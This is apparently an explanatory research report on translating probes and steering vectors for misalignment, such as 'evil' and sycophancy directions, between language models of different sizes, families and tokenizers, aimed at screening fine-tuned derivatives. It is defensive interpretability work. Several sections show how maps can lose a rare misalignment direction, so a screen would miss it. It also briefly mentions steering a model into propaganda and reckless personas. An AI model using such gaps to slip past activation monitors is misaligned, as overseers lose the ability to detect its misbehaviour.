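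Bello and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, each with its own vector. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 feature vectors to the 2B model's. The error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices, but that comparison may have been misleading. These vectors normally have length 1, which would make the size of the 2B dictionary √16,384 = 128, so an error of 114 would leave 79% of its squared size unexplained. Unrelated vectors of length 1 would leave about the same share, 1 − 3,584/16,384 = 78%, where 3,584 is the 9B model's hidden size. The steering experiments give better support, because vectors carried from the 2B model had much the same effect in the 9B model as the 9B model's own vectors.

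The hypothesis assumes that both models share a tokenizer and learned from the same or similar data. The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, but Qwen, Llama and Gemma each have their own, so the first assumption fails between families. The second fails at least in part, because each company assembles its own training data, though all of them draw heavily on the public web. Bello and colleagues describe transfer to other families as an open problem, with tokenizers as a major obstacle. They expect a linear map to exist when both assumptions hold, but one could still exist when they fail.

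### Features that only one model has

Crosscoders provide the most direct evidence against a fully shared set of features. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned from two models at once, in which each feature has a separate vector for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers.

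An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of their 131,072 features for Llama alone, 5% for Qwen alone and the rest for both. They chose these percentages in advance, so they don't measure how much the models differ.

The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's vector made Qwen produce propaganda, and subtracting the vector produced a more truthful answer. One of Llama's features did something similar for American exceptionalism.

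To check that a feature belonged to only one model, they used an exclusivity score. They fitted a linear map between the two models, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to carry the feature's vector across. They then steered each model with its version of the vector and asked a third model, Claude, to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is

exclusivity = 6 − similarity

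Both political features scored 5, the maximum. A feature for legal language made both models fixate on the word "problem", so it scored 5 for similarity but 1 for exclusivity.

Another feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This feature also scored 5, although Qwen presumably has some representation of islands. A high score therefore shows that this map failed to carry over the feature's effect, possibly because the map is flawed. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the related point that a model can encode knowledge of a concept without having a direction that matches the other model's.

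The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, each with a different random seed, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

It is unclear whether misalignment is more like the political features or the shared ones. Nadaf's finding that reckless personas exist in Qwen before harmful fine-tuning gives some reason to think other models have similar personas, because every large collection of web text contains reckless and villainous characters. The crosscoder's shared features were also enough to transfer a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen. However, in a comparison of two other models, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing copyright requests. If developers' safety training can create features exclusive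 to one model, part of the difference between aligned and misaligned behaviour may be exclusive too.

### What similarity implies about one rare direction

An overall similarity score is dominated by whatever varies most between texts. Suppose two models share one feature perfectly, with a variance of 100 in each, and each has a second feature with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. Their CKA is

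100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

A linear map between them would explain 100/101, or 99%, of the target's variance. Both figures are high, yet a probe that depended on the second feature would transfer no better than a random one. The same could easily happen with a misalignment direction, since models rarely behave maliciously on ordinary text.

A low CKA score is not conclusive either. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that some of Qwen's activations were up to ten times as long as the typical one, especially at the first token. CKA is very sensitive to such outliers, so a few can lower the score for two models that are otherwise similar.

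Using text that contains more misaligned behaviour would help, but it would not solve a problem that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises against the Platonic hypothesis, which is that measures based on how activations vary together cannot determine what a representation is about. A direction that responds to both malice and rudeness could represent either, and two models may match well on text where malice and rudeness occur together but differ on text that contains only one of them. Examples of polite malice and harmless profanity would therefore test for a shared misalignment direction better than ordinary web pages, however many were used.

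## How is a direction translated from one model to another?

To translate a direction, researchers run the same text through both models, fit a matrix that predicts one model's activations from the other's, and multiply the direction by that matrix. A steering vector and a probe need different matrices, even when they are the same vector in the source model. The result also depends heavily on the text, because the matrix holds little information about directions along which the activations for that text hardly vary.

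### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They took 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia and used each one both in full and cut in half, which gave 12,800 texts. They ran every text through both models in a pair and recorded the activation at the last token in one layer of each model. Using only the last token avoids matching the output of two different tokenizers.

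The texts were neutral and had no labels for truth or sentiment, so the map could not learn either concept from them. A translated direction could work only if both models already represented the concept along directions that the map had matched.

To fit the map, put the source model's activations in the rows of a matrix X and the target model's activations for the same texts in the rows of Y, then subtract the average row from each. The aim is a matrix M that makes XM close to Y. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, M would have 1,536 × 2,304 entries, or about 3.5 million, so an unrestricted fit would pick up a lot of noise. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large entries. It chooses the M that minimises

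‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

and the prediction for a single activation is h_T ≈ h_S M + b, where the constant b makes up the difference between the two models' averages.

The penalty shrinks the estimate more for source directions with small activations. If a direction is uncorrelated with the rest, ridge regression multiplies its unpenalised estimate by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared activations along that direction. With λ = 1, the estimate keeps about 99% of its size when s = 100 and about 1% when s = 0.01.

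The right λ therefore depends on the scale of the activations. Among texts of the same class, Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Over 100 texts, s would be about 1 for an average direction in Llama and at least 400,000 in Gemma, so λ = 1 would halve the effect of the Llama direction and leave the Gemma one almost unchanged. Syed used λ = 1.0 for every pair of models. Sadeghi and Becker chose λ by testing it on 3,200 held-out texts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses a simpler rule and sets λ to 1% of the average s.

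The text used to fit a map should also resemble the text on which the direction will be used. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps on 180,000 web documents and left out special tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat. With these maps, steering vectors for following instructions transferred poorly between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers suspect that leaving out the markers caused this, because they had computed the vectors at the end of prompts that contained them. Misalignment directions often come from the end of a prompt too, so the text used to fit a map for screening should probably include some in chat format.

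### Steering vectors and probes translate differently

Adding a steering vector v moves a source activation from h to h + v. The map sends these two points to hM + b and (h + v)M + b, and the difference between them is

(h + v)M + b − (hM + b) = vM

The steering vector for the target model is therefore vM. Sadeghi and Becker call this the steering law.

A probe w has to reproduce a score, and in the target model the only activation available is h_T. Recovering the old score means estimating the source activation from it, which takes a map in the opposite direction, h_S ≈ h_T N + c. Ridge regression gives N if X and Y swap places. The old score is then

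h_S · w ≈ (h_T N + c) · w = h_T · (wNᵀ) + c · w

The probe law states that the translated probe is wNᵀ, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N. The term c · w adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect AUROC, and it cancels when a screen subtracts the base model's score from the derivative model's.

As an example, suppose the target model stores the first number of each source activation at twice the size and the second at half the size. Then M = diag(2, 0.5), the matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the reverse map is N = diag(0.5, 2). The source vector (1, 1) becomes

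(1, 1)M = (2, 0.5) as a steering vector
(1, 1)Nᵀ = (0.5, 2) as a probe

The dot product of these two vectors is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and each has a length of √4.25, so their cosine is 2/4.25 = 0.47. Scoring two texts shows which one works as a probe:

| | Source activation | Source score with (1, 1) | Target activation | Target score with (0.5, 2) | Target score with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
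| Text 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| Text 2 | (1, 5) | 6 | (2, 2.5) | 6 | 5.25 |

The translated probe gives the old scores exactly, while the steering vector ranks the two texts the wrong way round.

The same mistake can be serious in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker translated a truthfulness probe from Llama to Gemma, it kept 89% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe with the probe law, but only 10% with the steering law. The loss was smaller between Llama and Qwen, where the steering law kept 62% one way and 74% the other, compared with 81% and 83% for the probe law. Using the probe law on a steering vector also causes errors. Gemma's truthfulness vector had 62% of the effect of Llama's own when translated with the steering law, but pushed Llama slightly towards false answers when translated with the probe law.

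A difference in means can be used as a steering vector or as a probe, so the choice of law is easy to overlook. Syed translated every misalignment direction as vM, the steering law, and used the result both to steer and to classify activations. This is defensible for classification if the target's own difference in means is a good probe, since vM estimates it. In Gemma-3-12B, the model's own difference in means was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness. Over twelve transfers, a difference in means translated by the steering law worked as a probe about as well as the target's own (a correlation of 0.95), and one translated by the probe law worked about as well as it had in the source model (0.98). Much of both correlations comes from the difference between Gemma and the other two models.

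To translate a single probe without computing all of N, one can score the neutral texts with the probe in the source model, then fit a ridge regression that predicts those scores from the target model's activations. With the same λ, this gives exactly wNᵀ, because ridge regression fits each output separately.

### Rescaling the result

Translation usually changes a vector's length, so the old steering strength no longer applies. Sadeghi and Becker scale the translated vector to a fixed fraction of the target activation's length before adding it. Activations at the layers they used typically had lengths of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. In Gemma, a push of 10% of the activation's length still disturbed predictions on neutral text about 100 times as much as in the other models, so they used 1% there. Chen and colleagues instead set each activation's component along the vector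 to its average on text with the desired trait, and recompute that average in the target model.

Scaling a probe to length 1 makes the old threshold useless. If the probe keeps its translated length and the constant c · w stays in, its score estimates the score on the source model, so the old threshold could in principle still apply. But the ridge penalty pulls these estimates towards the average, so a high threshold would miss some cases that the original probe would have flagged on the source model.

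### Choosing layers

A ridge map connects one layer with another, and two models of different depth have no obvious pairs. The simplest rule is equal relative depth:

source layer = target layer × (source depth / target depth), rounded down

If layers are matched by relative depth, layer 8 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B would pair with layer 14 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sadeghi and Becker worked about 44% of the way through each model, at layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma.

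The exact depth seems to matter less for probes than for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in each model, the AUROC of the best probe changed little from about three eighths of the way up onward. Steering affected Llama's truthfulness most at layer 10 and had almost no effect by layer 28. Syed paired each model's last layer with the other's, which is probably a poor place to steer from, judging by these results. However, Syed's native directions did reduce the unwanted behaviour there, so the best layer probably depends on the behaviour.

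Another approach is to measure which layers correspond. Chen and colleagues compared one layer of the smaller model with every layer of the larger one, using a method called SVCCA. SVCCA keeps only the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, finds pairs of directions (one from each model) whose values rise and fall together, and averages their correlations. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B had its highest average correlation with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Both layers are a little over three quarters of the way through their models, so here the measurement agreed with the simple rule.

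Sudakov and colleagues drop the assumption that each layer has a single partner. Their method, MATCHA, learns how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer:

1. A learned matrix converts the activation at each source layer into a short vector. Every target layer has a learned vector of the same length.
2. The dot product of a target layer's vector with a source layer's vector is a relevance score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source layers become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
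3. The source activations, multiplied by these weights and added together, give one mixed vector for the target layer.
4. A matrix shared by all the layers converts the mixed vector to the target's hidden size, and a small neural network adds a correction.

Training adjusts all these parts together to minimise the squared error over every target layer. The relevance scores depend on the source activations, so the weights change from one text to the next. Versions of MATCHA with fixed weights did worse on every retrieval measure.

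This flexibility means there is no single matrix M and hence no single translated vector. To reuse an old probe, Sudakov and colleagues convert the new model's activations into the old model's space and apply the probe there. With an affine map, this would give the same scores as the probe law. To reuse a steering vector, they convert the activation, apply the vector and convert the resulting change back. A conversion takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the extra step would hardly slow down a screen.

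The researchers differ in how much text they use as well as in how they pair layers:

| Source | Fitting data | Layers paired |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | last token of 12,800 Wikipedia texts | equal relative depth |
| Chen and colleagues | ordinary tokens of 180,000 web documents | highest correlation |
| Sudakov and colleagues | last token of about 1,000 conversations | learned mixture |
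| Syed | last token of 115 prompts | last with last |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | 100 million token pairs from web pages and chats | middle with middle |

### Orthogonal maps

A ridge map can stretch some directions and shrink others. An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect. To fit one, take the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which splits the matrix into a rotation U, a stretch S and another rotation Vᵀ, and leave out the stretch:

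XᵀY = USVᵀ, so Q = UVᵀ

If the hidden sizes differ, Q covers only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so N = Qᵀ and Nᵀ = Q. The steering law and the probe law therefore give the same vector.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses orthogonal maps to move the effects of fine-tuning between models, on the grounds that they prevent arbitrary rescaling of directions about which the data give little information. But *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) reports that orthogonal maps predicted activations much worse than ridge maps across 20 pairs of models, and even worse than a baseline with shuffled pairs. That comparison counts errors of scale, which orthogonal maps cannot correct. Scale matters much less for a direction that researchers will rescale anyway, and Sadeghi and Becker's orthogonal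 maps transferred probes about as well as their ridge maps in ten of twelve cases.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) fitted their maps on words instead of texts. For each word that is a single token in every model, they computed the vector at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 of these vectors and used it to map the vectors for other words from one model to the other.

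To judge the translated vector, they compared its side effects on thousands of unrelated words with those of the target model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for a ridge map. Adding a rescaling before and after the rotation, to allow for how much each model's activations vary along each axis, raised its correlation to 0.77. Most of the ridge map's advantage over the rotation therefore seems to come from rescaling individual axes. Llama, Qwen and Gemma may be closer to rotated copies of each other than their different training would suggest, at least for the meanings of single words.

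### Paired affine maps

When M and N come from separate ridge regressions, they do not generally undo each other. Chen and colleagues train the two maps together and penalise any failure to return to the starting point. For models A and B, they minimise

error(A→B) + error(B→A) + α[error(A→B→A) + error(B→A→B)]

where each error is the average squared difference from the correct activation, and α = 1 in their experiments.

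If M and N undo each other, so that MN = I, then for any steering vector v and probe w

(vM) · (wNᵀ) = vMNwᵀ = v · w

The translated probe has the same dot product with the translated steering vector as the original probe has with the original vector. In the earlier example, both are 2.

Maps between models of different sizes can satisfy this only one way. Gemma-2-2B has a hidden size of 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B has one of 3,584, so a map from the larger to the smaller must discard at least 1,280 dimensions. Chen and colleagues replaced each model's activations with versions that had been mapped to the other model and back, then measured how much worse the model predicted text. The error rose by less than 1% for the 2B model and by 13% for the 9B model. Directions translated from the 2B model can likewise span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's dimensions, which could be a problem if the larger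 model represents some kinds of misbehaviour in the rest.

### Translation through a crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken translated vectors through their crosscoder, whose shared features each have one vector in Llama and another in Qwen. To carry a vector v from Llama to Qwen, they

1. find the ten shared features whose Llama vectors have the highest cosine with v,
2. use those cosines as weights, and
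3. take the weighted average of the same features' Qwen vectors.

In symbols, if cᵢ is the cosine for feature i and qᵢ is its Qwen vector,

v_T = Σcᵢqᵢ / Σcᵢ

With only two features and cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the result would be three quarters of one Qwen vector and one quarter of the other. They then rescale this mixture to the length of the original vector. Matching lengths makes sense here because they had already brought both models' activations to a common scale.

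This method shows which concepts make up the translated vector, whereas the millions of numbers in a ridge map are hard to interpret. But ten features may be a crude approximation. For Llama's "evil" vector, the highest cosine with any feature was 0.35, so the best match accounts for only about 12% of the vector's squared length. The method also leaves out features found only in Llama, so any part of v that depends on them is lost.

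The method averages the vectors a crosscoder uses to rebuild activations, so the result is best suited to steering. The crosscoder detects features with separate vectors, which would be a more natural starting point for a probe.

### What a well-fitted map can miss

The usual measure of a map's quality is R², the share of the target's variance that it predicts on new text. Like CKA, R² can be nearly perfect even when the map loses a rare direction. If a map loses only a misalignment direction with 0.1% of the variance, its R² is still 0.999. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the average direction has about 0.02% of the variance, so losing most directions would lower R² even less.

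Real maps leave far more room for such losses. Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text and 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Even at an R² of 0.70, the unexplained variance is 300 times that of a direction accounting for 0.1% of the total variance.

The ridge penalty adds to the problem when a direction mixes common and rare content. Suppose we fit a map on 10,000 texts, and v = (0.6, 0.8), where the first axis is medicine and the second is malice. Like most directions, medicine has a variance of 1 on these texts, which makes s = 10,000. Malice hardly appears in neutral text, so its variance is 0.001 and s = 10. Setting λ to 1% of the average s gives 100. If the target model represents both concepts in exactly the same way, a perfect map would leave v unchanged, but the ridge map gives

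vM = (0.6 × 10,000/10,100, 0.8 × 10/110) = (0.594, 0.073)

The cosine between the vector and the malice axis has fallen from 0.8 to 0.12, so a direction that was mostly malice is now almost entirely medical. The probe law would distort it in the same way.

A weaker penalty would preserve more of the malice direction but also more noise, because the fit has so little data along that direction. Adding text in which malice varies would supply that data, but the map may then learn the concept from the fitting text, which Sadeghi and Becker wanted to avoid.

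R² is a poor guide to whether a translated direction will work. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, its correlation with the success of the transferred intervention was −0.071 across the 20 pairs. A more informative test would be to score new texts with the original probe in the source model and the translated probe in the target model, and check how closely the scores agree. The texts would need to include some misaligned answers, because otherwise the scores might agree only because both probes detect the topic.

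Using too few texts loses part of the direction in a different way. If the only source activations in the fit are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), ridge regression has no data on the third axis and sends (0, 0, 1) to zero. In general, the map removes any part of v that is perpendicular to all the source activations in the fit. The formula for M also makes every translated vector a weighted sum of the target's activations on the fitting texts, so with n texts the translated vectors span at most n dimensions.

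Sadeghi and Becker used about three times as many texts as Llama-3.1-8B has dimensions, but Syed used only 115. Those prompts cover at most 115 of the 1,536 dimensions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or 7.5%, so a random vector would typically keep only 27% of its length (the square root of 7.5%) even before the penalty. A misalignment direction computed on the same prompts may keep more. The map's outputs in Gemma-2-2B also all lie in the same 115 or fewer of its 2,304 dimensions. Two unrelated vectors there typically have a cosine of at least 1/√115 = 0.09, compared with 0.02 in the full space, which makes a translated misalignment direction harder to distinguish from a translated random one.

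## What changes when the two models use different tokenizers?

To fit an activation map, researchers need pairs of activations that represent the same text. These pairs are harder to find when the two models' tokenizers split the text in different places, but researchers can get enough of them by using only the last token of each text or by matching tokens by the characters they cover. Nobody seems to have measured how much a different tokenizer weakens a transferred misalignment direction, but indirect evidence suggests that tokenizer differences hinder transfer less than training differences do.

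### Why token 7 differs between models

Each developer builds a vocabulary from its own sample of text. Common strings become single tokens, and rarer ones end up in pieces. Developers also set rules for special cases such as numbers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give these details for three tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Treatment of numbers | Tokens per 100 English words |
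|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | groups of up to three digits | 126 |
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | single digits | 128 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | single digits | 114 |

The rule for numbers alone can put two models out of step. Here are the first eight tokens of "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell", leaving out special tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
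| Llama 3.2 | 198 | 9 | was | the | year | the | Berlin | Wall |
| Qwen3 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | was | the | year | the |

Pairing by position would match Llama's activation at "Berlin" with Qwen's at "year". Both models process text from left to right, so Qwen's activation at "year" contains no information about "Berlin". Every later pair would also be off by two tokens.

How often tokens match depends on the models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* reports that 92.5% of tokens match position by position between Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, but only about 23% between Gemma 3 and either Qwen or Llama. Gemma's figure may be low partly because its tokenizer marks a space with a different character, so the same word can count as a mismatch unless the comparison removes these marks first.

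### Reading only the last token

The simplest solution is to compare activations only at the end of a text. The last token may differ between the two models, but by then both have processed the same characters, and attention can bring information from all the earlier tokens to that point. Syed did this, as did Sadeghi and Becker. When Sadeghi and Becker instead took the maximum over all tokens, true and false answers were less well separated in all three of their models, as were positive and negative reviews.

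Averaging over all tokens also avoids pairing, but it can make unrelated inputs look nearly identical. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the average activations for almost any two words, even unrelated ones, had a cosine of about 1.000. A single early token had such a large activation that it dominated the average, so the researchers had to leave out the first token.

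Reading only the last token gives one pair of activations per text, whereas *Ventriloquist LLMs* matched tokens throughout 4,000 exam questions and got about 1.55 million pairs. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, however, so the extra pairs are partly redundant. The last token of a prompt also captures the model's state only before it answers, so it may miss misbehaviour that begins halfway through a long response. Anthropic's persona vectors average activations over whole responses, and a map fitted only on last tokens may translate them less accurately.

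Chat templates also differ between model families. A chat template is the fixed format in which a chat model receives a conversation, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends. Qwen, Llama and Gemma each have their own. The last token of a formatted prompt usually belongs to the template, such as the line break after the marker that opens the model's turn. Templates can also add text. Qwen2.5's inserts a default instruction saying that the model is Qwen, and Llama 3.2's inserts a date, so the two models no longer receive the same characters.

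A template that shifted every activation by the same amount would do little harm, because the map subtracts each model's average and a screen subtracts the base model's score. But a template may also change how activations differ between prompts. No one seems to have published a measurement of how this affects a translated direction.

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by using plain text without a template. Plain text is less suitable for studying emergent misalignment, which concerns how a model answers as an assistant. A screen should probably use each model's own template to fit the map and to compute scores. It should also use the same template for a derivative and its base, unless the derivative's developer changed the template.

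### Matching tokens by text

To get enough pairs for their crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken matched tokens throughout each text. Their algorithm works through the two token sequences together:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Turn the next token in each model back into text. If the two strings are the same, pair the activations and move on.
3. If they differ, add the next token to whichever string is shorter and compare again, until the strings match.
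4. Pair the activations at the last token of each group, discard the others and continue after both groups.
5. If no match is possible, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

In the paper's example, one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198". They don't match, so it adds "9" to "198", and both strings are now "1989". It then pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's at "9". The second model's activation at "198" is left unpaired because the first model has no activation partway through the number.

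For the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 tokenizers in the table above, the same steps produce two pairs. The first pairs Llama's "198" with Qwen's "8", since both models have processed "198" by that point, and the second pairs each model's final "9".

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts for each of two pairs of models. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B:

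| | Llama and Qwen | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Texts aligned to the end | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Failures | 8 | 9 |
| Failures in chat format | 7 | 7 |
| Failures with special characters | 6 | 8 |
| Failures with non-standard quotation marks | 3 | 6 |
| Failures with emoji | 1 | 4 |

The other characters that caused failures included arrows and box-drawing lines. With so few failures, the missing text should hardly affect a map. However, the success rate only measures whether the algorithm reached the end of a text, not whether the paired activations represent the same thing. In the example, "1989" has its own vector in one model's vocabulary, while the other model has to combine two tokens to represent the year.

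The algorithm's first step, which skips special tokens, may matter more than its failures. A map fitted on these pairs has no data from the chat template, where researchers often read a misalignment direction. Chen and colleagues suspected a similar omission when their instruction-following vectors transferred poorly. A simple remedy would be to add a pair for each prompt, taken from the last token of each model's template.

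*Ventriloquist LLMs* pairs every token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later. Starting from Qwen3, this rule would pair each of the tokens "1", "9" and "8" with Llama's "198". In the first two pairs, Llama has processed digits that Qwen has not, which adds noise to the map. The window method avoids this by keeping only the points where both models have processed the same text.

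### How much does the tokenizer matter?

Bello and colleagues made a shared tokenizer a condition of their linear hypothesis, and there is some evidence that sharing one helps. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana converted one model's final activations with an affine map and used another model's output matrix to choose the next token. They did this for 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters and had two other language models rate the resulting text out of ten. The ratings correlated with the share of tokens that matched by position (0.898). Every pair that combined Gemma with another family produced incoherent text.

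Tokenizers may not have caused the difference, because Gemma also differs from the other models in its training data and design. Tokenizers also cannot explain all of the results. About 67% of tokens match between Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-14B whichever one is the source, but the text scored 4.13 when Mistral-Nemo was the source and 1.86 when Qwen was. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B share a tokenizer, but the text scored only 1.83 with the smaller model as the source.

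Writing text also depends much more on the tokenizer than reading a direction does. If Qwen is about to write "1989", its activation predicts the token "1", whereas Llama's output matrix would need to produce "198". A probe at the end of a prompt doesn't require the models to predict the same next token. Sadeghi and Becker's translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of each target model's own probe, even between Gemma and the other two models, whose tokenizers have little in common with Gemma's.

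To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer, including the three in the table above. The models share a one-billion-parameter design, a collection of training text and their starting weights. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies also started with the same vector in each model. Each model processed 100 billion tokens during training, so models with longer tokens were trained on more text, from about 100 gigabytes for a byte-level tokenizer to 471 for Gemma 2's.

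*TokSuite* compares how well its models cope with misspelled, reformatted and translated questions, but does not test whether directions transfer between them. *TokEval* (2026) covers 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokenizer configurations, and *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in a single setting. None of these experiments appears to test a misalignment direction. The *TokSuite* and *TokEval* models are public, though, so researchers could fine-tune them on the same harmful data and compare directions translated from another model with native ones. Models this small and lightly trained may not show much emergent misalignment, which would make the test harder.

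A tokenizer may determine whether a model learns a feature at all. In an experiment on adding six-digit numbers, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits with one that keeps most of them whole. Only the model with the three-digit tokenizer developed a representation of each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10, so no activation map could translate a direction for those remainders into the other model. Numbers are an extreme case, however, because the tokenizer determines whether the model has access to their digits. Misalignment involves many words and situations, so it probably depends much less on how any one string is split.

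Another approach is to replace the tokenizer of a finished model. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes giving Llama-3.2-3B the tokenizer of Qwen2 and training it to imitate the original Llama. The converted model performed about as well as the original on three benchmarks. These results don't show whether a direction found in the original model would still work in the converted one, because a model can keep its abilities while its internal coordinates change.

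*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) provides better evidence on the coordinates. The researchers converted OLMo-3-7B to read bytes instead of tokens. New layers group the bytes into patches, OLMo's own layers process the patches, and more new layers turn the results back into bytes. The conversion included further training of OLMo's own layers. The researchers then subtracted the base OLMo's weights from those of a version that others had trained to follow instructions, and added the difference to the matching layers of the converted model. The converted model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained OLMo.

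Those weight changes only work in OLMo's coordinates. If the conversion had rotated the activations, the added weights would have read and written along the wrong directions, and the score would probably not have risen. A misalignment direction might therefore also still work after a change of tokenizer. However, Minixhofer and colleagues trained the new layers to place patch boundaries where OLMo's token boundaries had been, which made this an easier case than a completely different way of splitting text. They also found that adding weight differences does not work for every instruction-trained model. The experiment started from an already trained model, so it provides little evidence about two models trained with different tokenizers from the beginning.

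### Derivatives with a new vocabulary

Some developers extend a base model's vocabulary, often to make the model more efficient in another language. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports adding more than 80,000 tokens to Gemma 3 12B for Ukrainian. The extended model scored 77.27 on a set of classification-style tasks, and the original scored 78.18.

Every new token needs a starting vector. One common method, which *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) sets out, is to average the vectors of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split it:

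E′(t) = [E(t₁) + … + E(tₙ)] / n

Here E gives a token's old vector, and t₁ to tₙ are the pieces of the new token. If a Llama derivative added "1989" as a token, and the vectors for "198" and "9" were (4, 0) and (0, 2), the new token would start at their average, (2, 1). Existing tokens keep their vectors, so the extended model starts in the base model's coordinates.

Replacing the whole vocabulary is a bigger change, but it has become easy. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) presents a method that builds every new vector within the base model's existing embedding space, without training. The method is part of mergekit, an open-source toolkit for combining models, so screeners may well come across derivatives made this way. Other methods use training. In *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), a model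 with the new tokenizer learns to imitate the same model with the old one. The most drastic example is in *One Byte, One Token* (2026), where the vocabulary of a 27-billion-parameter model shrank from 248,320 tokens to 384. The model's mathematics and coding scores hardly changed, but it lost 4 to 6 points on Chinese exams and on following instructions without a reasoning step.

The hidden size and layers stay the same in all these cases, so a direction from the base model is a reasonable starting point. The score is harder to interpret, because part of the difference between the derivative and its base may come from the tokenizer. A screener should first check whether both tokenizers split the prompts in the same way. A tokenizer extended for Ukrainian may still split English prompts as the base tokenizer does, and the comparison is then the same as for any other derivative.

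If the tokens differ, the screener can compare activations at the last token. If a harmless derivative with the same new tokenizer exists, the screener can also score it to see how much the tokenizer alone changes the score. The screener can also use neutral text to fit a map from the base model's activations to the derivative's. If the derivative still uses the base model's coordinates, the map should leave most activation directions in that text roughly unchanged.

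## Do translated probes and steering vectors work across sizes and families?

Translated probes for ordinary concepts such as truthfulness usually work nearly as well as the target model's own, even between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Translated steering vectors are less reliable, since many keep more than half of their effect but some have no effect. The evidence comes from five studies of small open-weight models, and the two that compare different sizes of the same model are early results from 2025.

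### Across sizes

To test an activation map, Chen and colleagues ran text through the earlier layers of one model, used the map to convert the activations, and had the remaining layers of a second model predict the next token. They measured the loss, where lower is better. A loss of L means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−L.

| Starts → finishes | Loss of the first model alone | Loss of the second model alone | Combined loss | Increase over the second model |
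|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia-160m → Pythia-70m | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
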